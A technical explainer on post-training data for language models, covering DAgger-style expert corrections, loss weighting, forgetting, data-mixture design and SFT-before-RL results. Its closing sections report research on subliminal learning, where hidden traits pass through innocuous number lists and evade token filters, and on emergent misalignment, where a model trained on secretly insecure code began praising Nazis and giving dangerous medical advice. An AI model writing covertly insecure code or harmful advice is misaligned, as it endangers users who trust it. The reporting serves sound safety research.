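Better-fitting traces still don't show a student how to continue from its own mistakes. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, began from the fact that a learner's actions affect its later inputs, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test examples come from one fixed distribution. DAgger repeats four steps:

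1. Let the current student act.
2. Ask the teacher what it would do in each state the student reached.
3. Add these states and answers to the dataset.
4. Retrain the student on the whole dataset.

The student's actions produce the context, and the teacher's actions in that context are the training targets. If the teacher can recover from any single mistake with limited additional error, a student trained on this data has an error that grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T².

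Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to software repair in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn, the teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, wrote the action it would take, and a random draw decided whether to carry out that action or the student's. The teacher acted less often as training went on, so early runs could reach useful states despite a weak student, while later runs resembled the student's own. After training on 2,338 tasks, students with four and eight billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified. On-policy distillation, the best of the alternatives tested, reached 23.4% and 26.2%. On 100 tasks held out from the training collection, the lead was only one task for the smaller student and three for the larger.

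Querying the teacher at every turn takes a lot of compute because each query can require it to reprocess the whole history. Lauffer adds that isolated corrections don't form a complete run that unit tests could check. In Scale's alternative, on-policy expert corrections, the student starts the task, and the expert takes over partway through and finishes it. The team keeps the run if the final code passes the tests. The loss covers only the expert's part because training on the student's part lowered performance.

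Scale compared this data with complete expert runs and complete student runs, using SWE-smith tasks for training and students with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Corrections consistently beat expert runs alone, and a mixture of the two did best, improving the larger model by several points on SWE-bench Verified. Complete student runs often did harm, even though they matched the student's own outputs and had all passed the tests. Some contained repeated actions or needless file reads, which training then reinforced, so the team had to filter these out.

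### How long the teacher should continue

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares teacher continuations with additional full demonstrations, and counts the cost of all the teacher's output, including text that a filter later discards. An initial student, trained on full demonstrations, attempted each task, and the teacher took over at a random point for a limited number of steps. The team then retrained the base model on the demonstrations and continuations together.

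The table shows the shortest continuation that clearly improved on the initial student and at least matched the best result from full demonstrations. Gains are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Student | Teacher steps | Gain over initial student | Gain over best result from full demonstrations | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, with a search tool | Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 1.55 (1.19 to 1.91) | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20.4% |
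| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, terminal tasks | Qwen3-8B | 3 | 7.65 (1.77 to 13.65) | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 82.7% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | Qwen2.5-0.5B | To the end | 3.96 (1.45 to 6.53) | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 4.9% |

The evidence is strongest for the terminal tasks, though the intervals are wide because the benchmark has only 70 tasks. On ALFWorld, the advantage over full demonstrations could be due to chance.

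A single teacher step is often too short to show a recovery. On the terminal tasks, three steps beat one by 7.76 points and cost 11% more, because the expensive part is reading the student's history, which the teacher does once. Very long continuations can also be poor examples. In a version that continued only failed HotpotQA runs, dropping everything after the third step removed 1.6% of the training tokens and raised accuracy by 0.34 points. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* suggests that long continuations often come from a teacher that is also struggling.

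The short continuations also did well against methods that train on the student's own outputs. On HotpotQA, RL needed 4.5 to 5.6 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, three-step continuations reached 77.2% after 0.67 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation peaked at 72.9% in a run of 9.9 GPU-hours. These tests cover one round of data collection. They also use small students, with half a billion parameters in the case of the distillation result, so the ratios may not hold for larger models.

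### Weighting expert tokens during reinforcement learning

A team can also leave the expert's data unchanged and limit its influence on the student. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and tracked its accuracy on MATH problems. Accuracy fell during the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level as the model adapted to R1's style, then fell again as the model overfitted. The success of RL after SFT therefore depends on when the team stops the SFT.

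Their method, CHORD, combines both losses in every update:

L = (1 − μ) L_RL + μ L_SFT

Running SFT and then RL is the special case in which μ, the weight on the SFT loss, starts at 1 and switches to 0. One version of CHORD lowers μ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps. A second version keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies each expert token's loss by p(1 − p), where p is the student's probability for the token. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. It cuts the loss from 9.2 to about 0.0009 on a token with probability 0.0001, but only from 0.69 to 0.17 on a token with probability 0.5.

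LUFFY (Yan et al., 2025) adds expert solutions to the groups of answers that GRPO compares. If seven attempts by the student fail and the one expert solution succeeds, the average reward is 1/8, so the expert solution scores 7/8 above average and each attempt 1/8 below. If the group instead contained eight failed attempts, none would differ from the average and the model would learn nothing from the group. LUFFY also adjusts the importance ratio that weights the expert's tokens.

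Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on mathematics, with MMLU-Pro as a check on general reasoning. Scores are in per cent.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 |
| SFT, best checkpoint | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 38.4 |
| RL alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 |
| SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 |
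| CHORD, falling μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 |

Token weights gave the best balance, but they beat SFT followed by RL by only about one point on each AIME contest. They also preserved more of the student's style. The student's answers averaged 2,444 tokens with token weights, compared with 6,081 for the version with falling μ and 6,132 for the expert's solutions. The comparison is less fair to LUFFY, which was designed for base models and trained on 45,000 examples instead of the 20,000 used here.

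*TSRL* (2026), a method for agents that learn a series of tasks, adds expert supervision only in states that are hard for the student. The aim is to use demonstrations without making the model forget what it learned earlier.

### What off-policy training makes a model forget

Training a model on a new task can weaken its older skills, and scores on the new task don't measure that loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT made similar gains but weakened older skills.

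The KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose it initially gives an image of a 4 the labels "4", "8", "9" and "2" with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.01. Removing "9" and rescaling the rest gives the nearest correct distribution, at a divergence of log(1/0.81), or 0.21. Labelling the image "2" every time is just as correct but has a divergence of 4.6.

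When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the nearest correct labels, the classifier forgot even less than it did with RL. SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the data, not the SFT loss, causes most of the forgetting.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern with larger models. The SFT data in this table came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. "Gain" is the percentage-point improvement on the target task. "Drop" is the average percentage-point loss on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

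| Student and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
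| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing RL's usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most settings. A simpler RL algorithm learned less but forgot little. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the limited forgetting to the on-policy data. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then fell short on the target task even with more training.

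Training on filtered samples from the original model still caused substantial forgetting, even though those samples approximate the nearest correct distribution. Evidently, training on data close to the original model's outputs does not guarantee that the trained model stays close to the original. Generating new samples at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem, and accuracy was similar to or better than with SFT on the larger model's answers. Scale's agents, by contrast, got worse when trained on their own successful runs, perhaps because a long run can contain many more bad habits than a short answer.

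### Later tests of the forgetting results

Other experiments cast doubt on KL divergence as a general explanation. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their setting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its earlier skill than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. SFT had changed the model's internal circuits more, which comparing outputs can miss.

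How much a student forgets during SFT also depends on how well the data suits it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from Qwen3-32B and found much broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in a Qwen3 student. The Qwen3 student also beat the RL models on a graduate-level science test outside its training domain. However, the Gemma student had already been through instruction training, while the Qwen3 student was a base model, so sharing a model family with the teacher may not fully explain the difference. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that mild SFT worked well, and attributes forgetting to strong updates in contexts that don't match the student's own.

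On-policy training also causes forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful outputs from RL runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. For each problem, they measured how far the final success rate had fallen below its earlier peak. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, the average fall was 7.9 points with the original order and 3.6 with the shuffled order. The model solved 51.9% of problems at least once in 64 attempts with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task, though it gave higher final accuracy in two of them.

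The order matters because RL provides no learning signal on a problem when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Once the model has mastered a problem, further attempts no longer reinforce the skill, and later updates can weaken it. Adding earlier successes to each batch reduced the forgetting in all six settings, so old, off-policy outputs can protect a skill that fresh outputs no longer reinforce. This doesn't contradict the 2025 results, which measured losses on unrelated tasks.

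### When the data is too close to the student

Data that resembles the student's own output may teach it little. Zhang, Hans and colleagues (2026) argue that purely on-policy training confines a model to its existing abilities and stalls on problems where every attempt fails. They propose blending the teacher's and student's scores for each next token during generation and reducing the teacher's share over time.

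ReDiST supports part of this argument. Choosing among the student's unedited drafts gave 57.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while adding the rewriting model's corrections gave 68.6%, so the student benefited from new content in a familiar form. Yang's comparison of teachers is consistent with this, since the text that least surprised a student did not come from its best teachers.

Methods that limit the effect of surprising tokens can also prevent the student from learning what it most needs to learn. Suppose a company's documents name the engineer responsible for a product, and the student gives that name a probability of 0.0001. CHORD's weight reduces the name's contribution to training to almost nothing, as it would for an equally improbable turn of phrase, because the weight depends on the student's probability and not on whether the token is unfamiliar in fact or in style.

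Some tasks require a large change in the student's output distribution. If a student solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, even the nearest distribution that always solves it has a divergence from the original of log(100,000), or about 11.5. A student learning such a task has to move far from the original model on those prompts, so staying close to that model can't protect its other skills. The 2025 comparisons of forgetting used tasks on which RL could already find some correct answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks the student almost never solves.

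## Combining sources into a training mixture

Most post-training datasets combine several sources, so a team has to decide how much of each to include. The proportions depend on whether the team counts examples or tokens. Suppose a dataset has 90,000 chats that average 500 tokens and 10,000 reasoning traces that average 15,000. The traces are 10% of the examples, but they contain 150 million of the 195 million tokens, or about 77%.

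### Examples, tokens and the loss

If source i supplies a share wᵢ of the examples, and its examples average Lᵢ tokens, its expected share of the tokens is:

wᵢLᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ

Lᵢ should count only unmasked tokens. A 20,000-token agent transcript with 15,000 tokens of tool results therefore counts as 5,000 tokens. In the example above, the traces' share of the examples would have to fall to about 3% for them to supply half of the tokens.

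The way the software averages the loss can change these weights again. If it adds up the loss over a batch and divides by the number of unmasked tokens, every token counts equally and the traces have 77% of the weight. If it averages within each example first and then across examples, the traces have only 10%, and one token in a chat counts as much as 30 tokens in a trace.

*TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its loss as an average over the trained tokens in one record, where each record contains one long context followed by several questions and answers. If every record counts equally, splitting such a record into separate examples would give the same text more weight.

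Packing, which joins several examples into one long sequence to save computation, also affects how much each example counts in the loss. When the packed sequences are nearly full, averaging the loss within each one gives almost the same result as counting every token equally. In the first of two SFT stages for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA packed its data into sequences of 294,912 tokens, enough for about 590 of the chats above or 20 of the traces. The second stage used sequences of 515,000 tokens.

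### NVIDIA's 40-billion-token blend

When NVIDIA built the SFT data for Nemotron 3 Ultra's reasoning specialist, it set each source's share by token count because answer lengths varied so much between sources. It did not train the main model on this blend.

| Component | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Science and other academic subjects | 23.5 billion | 58.75% |
| Mathematics, including proofs | 9.45 billion | 23.63% |
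| Competitive programming | 4.05 billion | 10.13% |
| General instructions and conversation | 3.0 billion | 7.50% |

The general component was meant to preserve broad skills while the model specialised. If a source had more data than its token budget allowed, NVIDIA dropped examples at random. If it had less, NVIDIA repeated examples, keeping the proportions within the source where it could. For example, a source with a budget of 4 billion tokens and an average of 10,000 tokens per example needs 400,000 examples. A team with 600,000 would drop a third, and a team with 100,000 would use each four times. NVIDIA made one pass through the finished blend, but the student saw the repeated examples more than once.

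OpenThoughts3, by contrast, is 71% mathematics, 21% programming and 8% science, counted by examples. Guha and colleagues took this ratio from their previous dataset, which had produced a strong and balanced model. The science share is far below the 59% in NVIDIA's dataset, partly because NVIDIA counted tokens instead of examples and included subjects outside the sciences in its science data. Neither team published a test of its overall split against alternatives, so the success of the two models doesn't show that either split was the best choice.

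### Testing sources one at a time

Ettinger and colleagues describe how the Olmo 3 team chose data in two steps for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Researchers first tested individual sources in small, quick experiments. The team then ran centralized tests of complete candidate mixtures, checking the quality of the resulting base model and how well it responded to post-training.

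The same approach works for SFT. A team can fix a base mixture of, say, 100,000 examples, add 20,000 from one candidate source, and compare the model trained on the result with a model trained on the base alone. Repeating this for each source lets the team compare the sources. In Olmo 3's test of this kind, adding WildChat prompts raised the average score by five points.

Adding data also makes the dataset larger, so a fair control would add 20,000 more examples of the kind already in the base. Testing each source separately also can't detect overlap between sources. Two sources might each add three points alone but only three points together because they teach the same skill, so a team still needs to test the complete mixture.

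### Tulu and SmolTalk

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared two large open SFT mixtures by training the same models on each with the same settings. Tulu, the SFT mixture from the Tülu 3 recipe, has about 940,000 examples. SmolTalk, which Hugging Face built for small chat models, has about 1.04 million.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled nearly every example in Tulu and SmolTalk by task and quality. Mathematics made up 36% of Tulu and 23% of SmolTalk. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together made up about 10% of Tulu and 30% of SmolTalk. About 95% of Tulu's conversations had a single turn, while 70% of SmolTalk's had several.

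The researchers also built a third mixture, TuluTalk, from the best-rated examples in Tulu and SmolTalk. For the first version, built from a tenth of the data, they selected examples almost entirely by quality. This cut the share of information-seeking questions to 12%, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk, and the Llama student did worse at programming and following instructions than it had with either original mixture. They then relaxed the quality threshold for underrepresented tasks, which added about 3,000 examples. Llama's score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 48.8% to 51.2%, although its instruction-following score fell slightly.

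The final TuluTalk has 808,000 examples. The table shows average scores, in per cent, over 14 benchmarks.

| Student | Before SFT | Tulu | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.74 | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 31.13 | 35.16 | 35.49 | 35.89 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 43.90 | 47.68 | 47.85 | 48.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.89 | 48.67 | 47.61 | 48.94 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.19 | 32.45 | 31.92 | 32.68 |

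Training on SmolTalk gave higher scores than training on Tulu for the Llama and SmolLM students, but lower scores for the Qwen students. TuluTalk, the merged mixture, scored highest for all five students, though never by more than half a point over the better of the two originals. Its consistent lead across students is stronger evidence in its favor than any single score.

A small difference in average score can depend heavily on one test. With Llama, SmolTalk's average was 1.06 points higher than Tulu's, and about two thirds of that lead came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Tulu has a larger share of mathematics than SmolTalk, and it scored 1.9 points higher on competition problems but 0.4 points lower on school mathematics.

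### How many sources to mix

The results of the two OpenThoughts projects seem to conflict on source diversity. In both, the researchers ranked sources by how well a student model did after training on each one alone, then combined the top two, four, eight or more in equal shares, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The table shows plain average scores in per cent. The three columns use different students and benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

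| Sources mixed | OpenThoughts3, programming questions, 31,600 examples | OpenThoughts-Agent, 10,000 runs | OpenThoughts-Agent, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 16.7 | not tested |
| 2 | 41.3 | 18.1 | not tested |
| 4 | 38.6 | 18.2 | 34.7 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 17.5 | 36.9 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 16.7 | 31.4 |
| 32 | not tested | 15.0 | not tested |

Guha and colleagues found that one or two sources worked best, and kept one for mathematics and two each for programming and science. Raoof and colleagues chose four sources for agents. At the larger scale, eight sources had a higher average score than four, but the lead was not clear on every benchmark. Sixteen sources did worse than four in all three experiments. At the larger scale, most of the evidence for this comes from software repair, where the score fell from 45.3% with four sources to 40.3% with sixteen. The drops on the two terminal benchmarks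 could be due to chance.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment mixed. OpenThoughts3 combined sources within one subject, where a second or third source mostly adds similar questions, though its finished dataset draws on five sources across three subjects. The agent experiments used a single mixture for all the skills they tested, and the best source, SWE-smith's artificial bugs, was narrow. The student trained only on that source scored 30.7% on software repair but 4.5% on Terminal-Bench. When trained on four sources, including people's questions about computers, it scored 29.3% on software repair and 8.2% on Terminal-Bench.

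The choice of mixture also depended on how the teams ranked the options. Raoof and colleagues rescaled the scores so each benchmark counted equally, which favours a balanced model. A team that cared only about software repair would have chosen SWE-smith alone from these shuffled 10,000-run mixtures.

Mixing sixteen sources did poorly because the total number of runs was fixed and each source contributed an equal share. In the 10,000-run experiment, SWE-smith's contribution fell from 10,000 runs to 625, and runs from weaker sources replaced the rest. The experiments therefore don't show that a small amount of data from a lower-ranked source does harm. A mixture with 90% from the top four sources and 10% from the next twelve might do better than either option in the table.

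Peng and colleagues found that mixing data during mid-training had a similar drawback. They turned agent records into three kinds of long-context exercise: finding a passage, combining several documents, and tracking changes to a file. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each kind alone and on a 3:4:3 mixture by tokens, using the same total number of tokens and the same subsequent SFT each time. On each of five long-context benchmarks, at least one kind alone beat the mixture. The largest gap was on long mathematical problems, where training on file tracking alone led to a score of 12.2%, compared with 6.7% for the mixture.

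### When the tasks run out

A team that limits itself to a few good sources eventually runs out of tasks. Raoof and colleagues had this problem when scaling up their agent data, since the Tezos source had only 997 distinct questions. They first had the teacher attempt the same tasks more times. When they increased the number of runs from 31,600 to 100,000, the 32-billion-parameter student's software-repair score rose by 3 points and its Terminal-Bench score fell by 2, both within the margin of error.

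A model then rewrote the Tezos questions, for example by adding constraints or making them harder. This produced more than 21,000 versions of the same 997 problems. With the rewritten questions, increasing the number of runs from 31,600 to 100,000 raised the software-repair score by 7.7 points to 55.7% and the Terminal-Bench score by 5.0 points to 26.2%.

This looks inconsistent with the team's earlier finding that rewriting tasks didn't reliably help. The difference is probably repetition, since rewriting helps little until the original questions repeat often. If Tezos supplies a quarter of the data, each original question appears about 2.5 times in a set of 10,000 runs and about 25 times in a set of 100,000. With 21,000 versions of the questions, each version appears only about 1.2 times in the larger set.

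The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the expanded dataset also included more runs of tasks that a small GPT model answered at length, a sign that those tasks were difficult. Some of the gain may have come from this change in task selection, since the software-repair score also rose even though the rewritten questions were about a blockchain.

Repeating questions did less harm in OpenThoughts3, where 16 answers per question worked about as well as one. Those experiments kept the total at 31,600 examples and used questions with long reasoning traces, so they don't show how often an agent task can be reused in a much larger dataset.

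### Predicting good proportions from small runs

There are too many possible mixtures to test them all. Five sources, adjusted in steps of 10%, already allow 1,001 combinations. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) reports that SFT teams still commonly give every source an equal share, weight sources by size, or set the proportions by hand. These methods take little compute, but a large source can overwhelm the others, similar tasks can make some of the training redundant, and small changes to the mixture can cause large swings in accuracy.

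*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) sorts the main alternative methods for choosing mixture proportions, most of them developed for pretraining, into three groups. Regression methods train many small models on different mixtures, then fit a function that predicts performance from the proportions. Proxy methods use signals from the training of a small model to set the proportions for a large one. Scaling-law methods fit a formula that predicts the loss under different mixtures.

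*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), from researchers at Apple and Sorbonne University, includes model size and the amount of data in the formula. The researchers fitted this formula on small pretraining runs of models below one billion parameters, then used it to predict the best mixture for an eight-billion-parameter model.

The best mixture depends on the total amount of data because skills improve at different rates. Suppose a model's error is 5/√a on programming and 1/b^0.25 on writing, where a and b are the numbers of programming and writing examples. With 20,000 examples in total, an equal split gives the lowest combined error. With two million, the best split is about 31% programming and 69% writing, because the benefit of additional programming examples shrinks faster. A team that found the equal split in a small test and used it at full scale would train on too much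 programming data.

A small run can also hide repetition, which, according to the full title of *Repetition Mismatch*, is why mixture experiments fail to scale. A 25% share for the Tezos questions, for example, looked good at 10,000 runs, but the same share at ten times the size meant ten times as many repeats. A more realistic small test would shrink each source in proportion to the total, so that every question appears as often as it will in the final run.

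The best mixture also depends on what the model is for. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) fits a law to models of several sizes, each trained on several mixtures. The user then weights the benchmarks to suit the model's purpose, such as balanced performance or specialisation in mathematics, and the method solves for the best proportions for a larger model.

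Some mixtures transfer between model sizes. *MergeMix* (2026) found a mid-training mixture with an eight-billion-parameter model and used it unchanged on a 16-billion-parameter one, where it beat a hand-tuned mixture. This test only doubled the model size, though, and mid-training uses far more data than most SFT.

*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that SFT proportions chosen with a small proxy model may not suit a larger one. Its method chooses weights for a given amount of data and accounts for how examples from one domain affect results in another. The paper tests the method on instruction following, mathematics and programming, and uses it to reweight popular SFT collections.

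In the experiments described above, small tests predicted full-scale results only some of the time. The four sources that Raoof and colleagues chose using an eight-billion-parameter student and 10,000 runs also worked well with a student four times as large and ten times as much data. But if they had relied on their small test of rewritten tasks, they would have rejected a step that helped at full scale. A small test could also have led to the rejection of TuluTalk's revised mixture. With a tenth of the data, it scored 48.55% with Llama, below SmolTalk's 48.88%, but the full version scored higher than SmolTalk. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise, which is another reason not to discard a mixture after one small run.

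### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

A team also has to decide when to use each kind of data. Teams usually run SFT before RL, because the model learns nothing in RL from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all attempts in a group of eight fail about 66% of the time. If SFT raises that chance to 24%, all eight fail about 11% of the time.

Raoof and colleagues tested this order on Qwen3-8B. They trained one copy on 10,000 SWE-smith runs and then applied RL with about 5,000 short programming problems. The table shows scores in per cent.

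| Training | SWE-bench Verified (100) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| RL alone | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| SFT on SWE-smith runs | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| SFT on 10,000 runs from the final mixture | 24.3 | 15.6 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| SFT on SWE-smith runs, then RL | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 21.7 |

RL added less than one point to the original model and 6.6 points to the fine-tuned one. SFT had already taught the fine-tuned model to operate the harness, so RL could improve its problem solving. The researchers observed that RL replaced long loops of thinking and searching with a shorter routine of exploring the code, making a change and submitting it.

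They conclude that "undertrained" SFT models benefit more from RL. This is plausible, because long training on one teacher's runs could make a model's attempts so similar that they succeed or fail together. But the published results include no RL run that starts from the model trained on 100,000 examples. The results show that some SFT before RL is much better than none, but not whether light SFT is better than heavy SFT.

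The finished models scored closer together. Over seven benchmarks, the model with light SFT and RL averaged 27.9%, while the one with SFT on 100,000 runs averaged 27.4%. The RL model did better on Terminal-Bench, at 13.5% against 10.9%, and the other did better on the full SWE-bench Verified, at 38.9% against 31.9%. RL required far fewer teacher runs but took about 1,100 GPU-hours.

The best tasks for SFT were not the best for RL. The short programming problems ranked 85th of 95 sources for SFT but first of eight for RL. SWE-smith ranked first for SFT, yet RL on its tasks left the average unchanged at 15.1%. The starting model had already trained on SWE-smith runs, so it may have had little left to learn from those tasks. Repeated RL runs can differ by about two points, too little to explain the 6.6-point gap between these two sources.

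In NVIDIA's results for the main Nemotron 3 Ultra model, RL also helped most where the model was weak after SFT. RL raised the score from 14.3% to 31.0% on BrowseComp, from 55.7% to 82.7% on telecom customer service, and from 4.8% to 46.3% on a test of avoiding invented answers. On IMOAnswerBench, where the model already scored 85.1% after SFT on millions of mathematics solutions, the score fell slightly to 84.5%.

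The results of SFT can guide the choice of RL data. NVIDIA's reasoning specialist was already strong in mathematics, programming and natural science after SFT, so the company ran RL mainly on subjects such as the humanities and sociology. Scores improved in all domains. For a further round of RL on programming, NVIDIA removed every problem that this specialist solved in all eight attempts. Training on the remaining 3,500 problems raised its LiveCodeBench score by 2.4 points.

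Preparation for RL can start before SFT. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and reasoning traces to Olmo 3's mid-training mixture to prepare the model for post-training. The reasoning models then went through SFT, DPO and RL, in that order.

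## Unintended traits and errors carried by training data

Teams usually judge a data mixture by benchmark scores, which cover only the behaviour they thought to test. The same data can give a student model a preference that no example mentions, or stop it from using tools it has been given. Some of these faults come from a single source, and others from the way a whole corpus was produced.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

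In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers create the teacher by telling an ordinary model in a system prompt that it loves, say, wolves. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard replies containing anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the prompt about wolves. In one setting, this raised the share of the student's answers about its preferences that named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

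A filter for words can't catch this, because the trait shows only in how often the teacher picks certain digits. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with code and reasoning traces. It appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. Let d be a small change in weights that turns the student into the teacher, and let the matrix J measure how the model's outputs respond to each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with learning rate η, moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The movement in the teacher's direction is then:

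d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, whatever text the student trains on. Suppose a model's tendency to write high numbers is 2a + b, where a and b are weights, and b also controls its preference for owls. The teacher's b is 0.3 higher than the student's, so its tendency to write high numbers is also 0.3 higher. Training the student only on the teacher's numbers changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that tendency. With a learning rate of 0.1, a rises by 0.06 and b by 0.03, so the student's preference for owls also rises slightly. In a different model, where the tendency is 2a − b, training on the same numbers would lower b.

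The theorem doesn't guarantee a large effect, and it doesn't explain transfer from a teacher with a system prompt, which has the same weights as the student, so d is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers this case. They found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student develops a similar vector during fine-tuning. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its lists, with the prompt still in place, eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a model without the prompt produced lists that transmitted the trait.

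This would also explain the need for a shared base model, because different models represent the same concept by different vectors. However, ordinary gradient descent didn't install the vector; the effect needed an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain the effect in language models.

Later tests suggest the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The matrices' rank sets how much they can learn. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32, weaker at much lower and higher ranks, and absent when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on Qwen's default system prompt, which the student had trained with. Without that prompt, the student named wolves in only 12.9% of answers. Blank and colleagues likewise found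 the effect only with low-rank training.

A general model trained on text from its own specialist models shares a base model with them, so it meets the main condition for transfer. But developers often train all the weights of such models, and in these experiments that produced no transfer. The strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is undisclosed, so the problem may not be limited to LoRA.

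Banning suspicious tokens does not reliably stop a teacher from passing on a trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, repeatedly banned the character that a prompted teacher overused most. A new overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and output format. When they banned all digits, a teacher prompted to love snails began to write "snail" in its lists, and when they banned the name, it wrote fragments such as "sna". Their widest ban still cut the trait's transfer to a student to about a quarter of its original level. Replacing the activity of the small circuit that wrote the trait into the teacher's output halved the transfer. When the trait came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt, the teacher mostly leaked the first fragment of the animal's name, and banning that fragment stopped transfer by that route.

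Testing the student only for the teacher's own trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also acquire related traits, sometimes more strongly than the original. The simplest precaution is to use a teacher with a different base model, though this gives up the close fit between teacher and student that often makes data effective.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

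Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the training task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The model sometimes responded to questions unrelated to code by praising Nazis, giving dangerous medical advice, or producing other harmful answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they picked to show the effect, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

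Training on either of two control datasets did not make the model broadly misaligned. One contained secure answers to the same requests. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The targets in this second control were identical to the original ones, so the difference came from the masked prompt. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code provided on request is consistent with an assistant that isn't malicious, whereas secretly insecure code fits a malicious assistant better.

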